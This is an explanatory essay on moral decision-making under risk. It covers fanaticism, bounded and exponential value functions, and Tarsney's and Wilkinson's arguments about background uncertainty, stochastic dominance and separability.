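People can accept wealth effects for gambles over money but reject them for gambles over benefits to others, such as lives saved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, more of the same material benefit is worth less and less to one person, but the benefit doesn't lose value in this way when it goes to someone else. For example, saving a third life does not matter less because someone has already saved two.

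It also gives a case in which concave value goes against everyone's interests. In one version, the first option gives a benefit to exactly one of 1,000 people, each equally likely to receive it. The second has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving all of them a slightly larger benefit. Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way but would get more from the second option. A strongly concave function of the total still ranks the first option higher, because benefits after the first few add little value.

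The main reason to want a concave function is to avoid what philosophers call fanaticism. If value rises in a straight line with the number of lives saved, even the tiniest chance of saving enough people is better than saving one person for certain. A function with an upper limit avoids this.

An exponential function has an upper limit and also satisfies Background Independence. But if the value of saving N people is 1 − e^(−N/1,000,000), saving 700,000 people for certain is better than an even chance of saving any number, however large. A 50% chance of saving five million people is also better than a 49.5% chance of saving any number. According to the encyclopedia, every function with an upper limit leads to trades like the second one.

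Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that caution should make little difference, because over a long series of moral decisions all but the most risk-averse people would prefer a policy of always choosing the option with the highest expected value. This argument is more persuasive for someone who makes many modest donations than for someone facing a single decision that could outweigh all the others.

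### Uncertainty about the distant background

So far, the background has been a known amount, but Tarsney considers a person who does not know how much value the rest of the universe contains. As with the retirement savings, this uncertainty can make the option with the higher average stochastically dominate the other.

In Tarsney's example, Methuselah is the only conscious being who will ever exist. He can have 100 more years of happy life for certain, or a 10% chance of 1,500 years. Tarsney thinks he may reasonably choose either. In a second version, whatever he chooses, a box also gives him a random number of happy or unhappy years, drawn from a Laplace distribution centred on zero with a scale of 10,000 years. His chance of ending with at least 100 happy years is then 50.0% if he takes the sure option and 50.2% if he gambles. The gamble also gives him a better chance of reaching or exceeding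 any other total, so he no longer has any reason to choose the sure option.

According to Tarsney, a person who cares about the total value in the world is in the same position, with distant galaxies in place of the box. The argument requires only that the person wants a good total and is unsure how much value the rest of the world contains. It applies even if they cannot affect those galaxies.

Tarsney then proposes that a choice is rational unless some alternative stochastically dominates it. Given realistic uncertainty about distant lives, which Tarsney estimates as an interquartile range of a billion lives or more, this rule comes close to expected value for everyday choices but leaves more freedom when probabilities are tiny. Suppose one option saves ten people for certain and another has a tiny chance of saving an astronomical number. With an interquartile range of a billion lives,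 the second option cannot dominate if its probability is much below 1 in 100 million. A wider range lowers this threshold. The rule therefore avoids fanaticism for the smallest probabilities, but it makes the choice depend on how uncertain a person is about distant lives.

Wilkinson regards that dependence as absurd too, and offers a case about the ancient Indus Valley. Suppose a person rejects fanaticism but accepts Background Independence. Their uncertainty about how well people lived in the Indus Valley makes a risky option dominate a safe one. If they spent years on research and learned the truth, they would judge the risky option no better, whatever they found. They can predict this now, yet they must still prefer the risky option until they do the research. Wilkinson concludes that it is better to accept fanaticism, and with it expected value.

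Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds neither this argument nor a related one by Beckstead and Thomas persuasive. The Indus Valley case relies on a reflection principle, roughly that a person who can predict what they would judge after learning more should judge that way now. Beckstead and Thomas rely on separability, the principle that adding the same background to two options never changes their ranking. Wilkinson explains in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that separability conflicts with stochastic dominance. Suppose a prize is worth 2 with probability one half, 4 with probability one quarter, 8 with probability one eighth, and so on. Option H pays this prize if a coin lands heads, and option T pays it if the coin lands tails, so the two are equally good. If H is then added to both as background, H plus H pays nothing half the time and 4, 8, 16 and so on the rest of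 the time. T plus H has the same chances of those amounts but pays 2 where H plus H pays nothing, so it is strictly better by stochastic dominance.

Wilkinson repairs separability by applying it only when the background is independent of both options. This seems reasonable, since a background that depends on the same coin as the options can act as a hedge. Events in ancient Egypt are normally independent of a present-day choice, so the Egyptology argument still holds.

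The repaired principle is still very strong. Pfanzagl's axiom, which covers only the addition of sure sums, allows only linear and exponential utility. Wilkinson shows that if the principle also covers uncertain backgrounds, then together with stochastic dominance it yields nearly all the verdicts of expected value theory. Exponential utility is ruled out because, when the background has thick enough tails, expected utility is minus infinity for every option and so cannot rank them.

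A person who applied this principle to money would stake their entire savings on an even chance of gaining 101% or losing everything. Few people would think that wise, and the principle has much less support for money than for lives. Adding savings to both sides of a bet makes the loss less damaging to the person who bears it, but adding distant lives to both sides of a moral choice doesn't make the people at stake any better able to bear their loss.
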